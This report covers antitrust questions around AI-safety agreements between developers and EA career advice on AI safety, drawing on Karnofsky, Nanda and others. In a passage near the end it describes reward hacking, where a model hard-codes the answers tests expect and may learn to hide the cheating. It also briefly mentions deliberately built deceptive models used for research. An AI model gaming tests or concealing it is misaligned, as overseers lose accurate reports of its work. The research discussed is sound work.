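Verfassungsblog's *Overcoming Big Tech AI Merger Evasions* (2024) argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft were avoiding EU merger control by forming partnerships with smaller AI developers instead of buying them. One example was Microsoft's agreement with the French company Mistral. Regulators have been paying more attention to AI. *AI, competition, and regulation* (2025), by the economics consultancy Oxera, asked whether they were responding to real risks or overreacting to past criticism that they had moved too slowly in other digital markets.

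American guidance on cooperation between competitors became less clear in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines describing the types they were unlikely to challenge. Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allowed.

No known court ruling has settled how antitrust law treats a safety agreement between AI developers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes several options. Antitrust agencies could issue new guidelines, or companies could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance. Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. It could also amend a law that treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to limit output. Felstead's amendment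 would allow such limits when they reduce a specific risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

The output exclusion matters because developers may one day want to pause together. In 2025, Felstead analysed a scheme in which all developers would stop similar work whenever one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers would face little legal risk if each decided alone to pause, but considerable risk if they signed a contract to do so. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be somewhat easier to defend. If the law required the pause, complying would not breach antitrust law.

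In practice, rivals have begun with safer forms of cooperation. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing agreement. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which resembled the mutual monitoring and red-teaming in Hua and Belfield's list. They tested only models that were already public, which limited both the value of the tests and the legal risk. Felstead suggested that they might have done this partly because they feared regulators.

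A harder case would arise if two developers found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and a government agency asked both to keep the details secret. Competition law would probably not prevent each company from deciding alone to withhold its findings. An agreement between them to withhold the research would be close to the strictest publication norms, which Hua and Belfield considered among the hardest forms of cooperation to defend. The agency's request would not protect them as a legal requirement would.

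## What did speakers tell people who wanted to work on AI safety?

According to EA Talks, Holden Karnofsky used his San Francisco talk, "Big needs in longtermism and how to help with them", to describe the work he most wished more people were doing for the sake of the long-term future, then took questions on any topic. Part of his job at Open Philanthropy was to direct money to longtermist projects, so people planning careers had good reason to listen. The recording is the longest from the San Francisco conference.

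The talk has no known transcript, and its abstract names no careers and doesn't mention AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the talk was about AI or how he answered the audience. His published advice from 2021 and 2023 gives an idea of his thinking before and after the talk, but he may have recommended something different in July 2022.

### Karnofsky's advice before and after the talk

In *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (2021), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky encouraged people early in their careers to think about aptitudes first. An aptitude is a broad skill that people can build in one job and take to another, such as managing projects, writing software or keeping information secure. He thought most people guess wrongly about where they will be in ten years, which makes it risky to plan a career around one role at one kind of organisation.

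He asked Wiblin to imagine two project managers. One hopes to manage projects at an EA organisation, and the other just wants to find out whether they are good at the work. Twenty years later, the EA organisations have all the project managers they need, but an AI company outside the movement has a new kind of job that needs similar skills. The first manager's plan has failed, while the second has spent the time on a question that bosses and colleagues could help answer.

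Karnofsky also believed that exceptional people were in far more demand than good ones, so how well people did their jobs would usually matter at least as much as which cause they chose. He highly valued being ready to switch if an important job came up. That might mean saving money, keeping in touch with other longtermists and being willing to take a large pay cut.

This advice suited a movement with few specific jobs to offer. In the same interview, Karnofsky said longtermists lacked a long list of tangible things they wanted to change. But people can follow the advice for years without doing anything about AI. Over the project managers' 20 years, AI would make ten jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by Hernandez's rule of thumb.

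In February 2023, seven months after the talk, Karnofsky recommended particular kinds of job in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He suggested AI safety research and engineering, information security, government and think-tank work, politics, forecasting, and helping other people into useful careers. He also listed other roles at AI companies, with reservations.

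He thought that one more good person in security might help as much as one more in alignment. Someone could steal a powerful model and use it recklessly, and AI companies were having trouble hiring people who could prevent the theft. He also wanted more researchers to build deceptive AI systems on purpose, under careful conditions, and test safety methods on them, much as medical researchers give mice cancer to study treatments. But he thought it better to stay out of AI and build skills than to rush into a job that was a mediocre fit.

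### Nanda's workshop on forming a view

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky advised readers to form their own views on the main risks of AI, work for an organisation whose leaders they trusted, or do both. Neel Nanda's San Francisco workshop was about forming one's own views, though his written advice also readily allows for working under leaders one trusts. He designed the workshop for people who knew something about AI safety but often deferred to others, adopting beliefs because people they trusted held them.

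Nanda recalled in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) that the pressure to think for himself had nearly driven him out of the field. People told him to form an "inside view", an argument he could follow from basic beliefs about the world to a conclusion without relying on anyone's authority. He thought this meant he had to work out alone, before he graduated, whether AI was a real danger and which research was best. Experts disagreed about both questions, so most of them must have been wrong about the problem he was trying to solve.

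He got past this by trying the work. He did three internships in a year, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, knowing he could still go into finance if they went badly. An OpenAI researcher told him that his own views had developed gradually on the job.

Nanda gave four reasons for forming a view. He thought the most obvious one, getting closer to the truth, was surprisingly weak, because it isn't hard to find several people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their beliefs. The second reason is that independent thinkers protect a community from information cascades. Suppose Nanda works on a problem because Alice thinks it matters. Bob wouldn't be convinced by Alice alone, but he joins when he sees two believers, and Charlie joins when he sees three. All of them are relying on Alice's judgement.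 Nanda took this risk seriously but wouldn't have spent more than 5% of his effort on it.

Nanda cared more about the other two reasons, motivation and the quality of research. People find it hard to work on something they don't believe in, and researchers need a sense of why their work matters to make many small decisions each day. He gave the example of a field with ten good researchers who all believe different things. Someone who trusts them equally should give each a 10% chance of being right, but he thought this person would achieve more by picking one at random and fully adopting that researcher's approach.

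The arithmetic is less clear than Nanda suggested. If only one of ten approaches is right, picking one at random gives a 10% chance of spending all one's time on the right one, while dividing the time equally guarantees spending a tenth of it there. The average time spent on the right approach is the same. Nanda's strategy of picking one is better only if a year on an approach is worth more than ten times as much as a tenth of a year on it, which is plausible for research that takes years to learn.

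### Taking one question through the steps

*Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, an unsigned set of slides that closely matches the workshop's abstract and Nanda's post, includes a worked example. It starts from the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI, meaning the risk that AGI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The first step is to break this into smaller claims:

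1. AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
2. By default, it will probably want to do something catastrophic.
3. If it wants to, it will probably succeed.
4. People can do something today to make this less likely.

Participants could give each claim a probability. With made-up figures of 60% for the first claim, 40% for the second if the first is true, and 50% for the third if both are true, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%.

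The next step is to examine one claim more closely. In the slides, the first claim is supported by three others: that a good enough language model would have human-level intelligence, that current methods keep improving with more computing power and data, and that there will be enough computing power by 2070. Each needs its own evidence. The last, for example, depends on forecasts like Hernandez's.

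Participants then look for counter-arguments. The slides suggest four against the second claim: companies have no economic incentive to build a dangerous system, smaller accidents will give warning, alignment will turn out to be easy, and AGI won't be the kind of thing that wants anything. If these arguments persuade someone to halve the second figure to 20%, the total falls to 6%. The exercise shows people which of their beliefs most affect their answer and which they have taken from others, though it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

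For beliefs people had taken from others, Nanda recommended asking researchers why, concretely, their work reduces the risk, then summarising the answer back to them and asking what was missing. He found that this quickly exposed anything he didn't understand. The aim was to understand the reasoning before deciding whether to agree.

### The case for deferring

Nobody can avoid deferring to other people completely. According to the slides, even a view on when AGI will arrive requires some knowledge of economics, hardware, international relations, finance and machine learning. Nanda pointed out that PhD students need years to form an inside view of a single research area, and he thought the question of whether AGI threatens humanity was much harder than most thesis topics. He was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research.

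He therefore told people they could be excellent engineers, research assistants or operations staff without a view of their own, and shouldn't feel guilty about following someone more competent. He tried hard to form his own views, but deferred a lot when he made big decisions. He suggested that, in the long term, people spend perhaps 10% of their time on high-level questions and most of the rest on actual work.

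This is sensible advice for anyone who might otherwise give up. Some people try hard and still don't reach a view, as a data scientist and EA organiser described in *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. But Nanda's test for whom to trust is harder to meet. He asked how much feedback experts get from the world, and was more willing to defer to mathematicians, who find out whether their proofs work, than to moral philosophers. By that standard, experts on whether AGI will cause a catastrophe deserve less deference than experts on how a particular model behaves, because they have had no chance to check their predictions.

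### Other career sessions

Habiba Islam ran a general careers workshop in San Francisco for people who had some ideas about what to work on but were still unsure. Its abstract doesn't mention AI. According to the podcast directory My Podcast Data, her workshop for 80,000 Hours at EA Global London in 2021 went through Karnofsky's aptitudes framework. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours at the time. Attendees who heard the same advice from Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours might have counted it as two independent opinions, the mistake behind the information cascades Nanda described. But Wiblin told listeners that 80,000 Hours usually framed career choice differently from Karnofsky.

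No AI career session is known from London or Washington in 2022. In Washington, Aric Floyd and Karolina Sarek spoke about founding charities in *Current Gaps in the Nonprofit Space*, which covered animal advocacy, biosecurity and global health. This is a ninth known recording from Washington, and including it barely changes AI's share across the three conferences. The closest match outside the three conferences is "Early-Career Opportunities in AI Governance", which Lennart Heim and Caroline Jeanmaire gave at EAGxOxford.

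### From building skills to filling jobs

Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* (2024) that two years earlier it had been hard to point to concrete ways to help. By 2024 he could list openings at the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and fellowships in American policy. Many of the jobs suited software engineers with no background in AI.

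He went further in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 and published that October. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, said that AI safety had once been mostly theory and persuasion, partly because AI systems weren't capable enough to be worth studying. He said it now offered plenty of well-defined projects, and he listed 39.

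One of Karnofsky's examples was reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. A model asked to write an app might just insert the answers that the tests look for. Researchers can try telling the model during training that this is fine, then telling it the opposite once people start using it. That way, training rewards the model for following instructions rather than breaking them. Karnofsky said this seemed to work to some extent. Researchers can count how often the model still cheats, but a lower count may also mean that it has learned to hide the cheating.

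His advice about jobs changed accordingly. In 2023 he had warned that in most of the roles he listed, people couldn't just take instructions and apply narrow skills. In 2025 he told people to find an organisation they liked, get a manager and try what the manager asked. Wiblin introduced the interview on the EA Forum with Karnofsky's remark that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them". Karnofsky still advised people to choose the job that fits them best when several look equally valuable.

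Newcomers therefore have less need to settle every big question before they start, which supports Nanda's relaxed view of deference. But Karnofsky was describing projects he knew about, and he didn't promise that every applicant would find a job. Career advisers have also turned toward AI. A new edition of Benjamin Todd's careers book, *80,000 Hours*, came out in May 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* described it as fully rewritten for AI.

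### Should people who worry about AI join AI companies?

Many of these jobs are at the companies building the most powerful AI. In February 2023 Karnofsky called it a "pretty reasonable take" that people in non-safety roles there might do more harm than good. In an interview that July, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), he said that a careful company could fund safety research, influence regulation and use its best systems to make later ones safer, but that it could also leave everyone less time to prepare. At first he wasn't sure that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, but said this might not last.

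Karnofsky's case for joining is that some safety work requires a company at the frontier. Such a company can develop protections cheap enough for rivals to adopt, press rivals to be responsible by attracting staff who care about safety, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave. He also rejected the idea that every developer would slow down if the others did, telling 80,000 Hours that many didn't believe in the risks, or didn't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

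Critics who accept much of this can still object that a company has to keep building more powerful models to stay at the frontier, which encourages its rivals to speed up and may cancel out the benefits of its safety research. Karnofsky agreed that slower progress would be better, other things being equal. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the extra competition speeds up progress and how much the safety work reduces risk, and both are hard to measure. The balance of benefit to harm is better for someone hired to work on safety or security than for someone hired to make models more capable.

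Karnofsky compared his approach to campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which companies agreed to affordable changes much faster than governments passed laws. The comparison also supports working outside AI companies, because the cage-free campaigners didn't work for the companies they persuaded. He said that outside groups were doing excellent work and that not everyone should join Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. He said nobody would have seen him as neutral at a nonprofit either, so he gave up less by joining than most people would.

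In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that AI companies needed to remove some of the promises to pause unilaterally from their safety policies. He preferred vaguer commitments, because the field was changing quickly and people would still ask whether a company was honouring their spirit. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. The decision is consistent with Karnofsky's view that a pause by one company would mostly help its rivals. It also strengthens the critics' case, because anyone who had joined Anthropic partly for its promise to pause could no longer rely on that promise, and outsiders will find a vaguer one harder to check.
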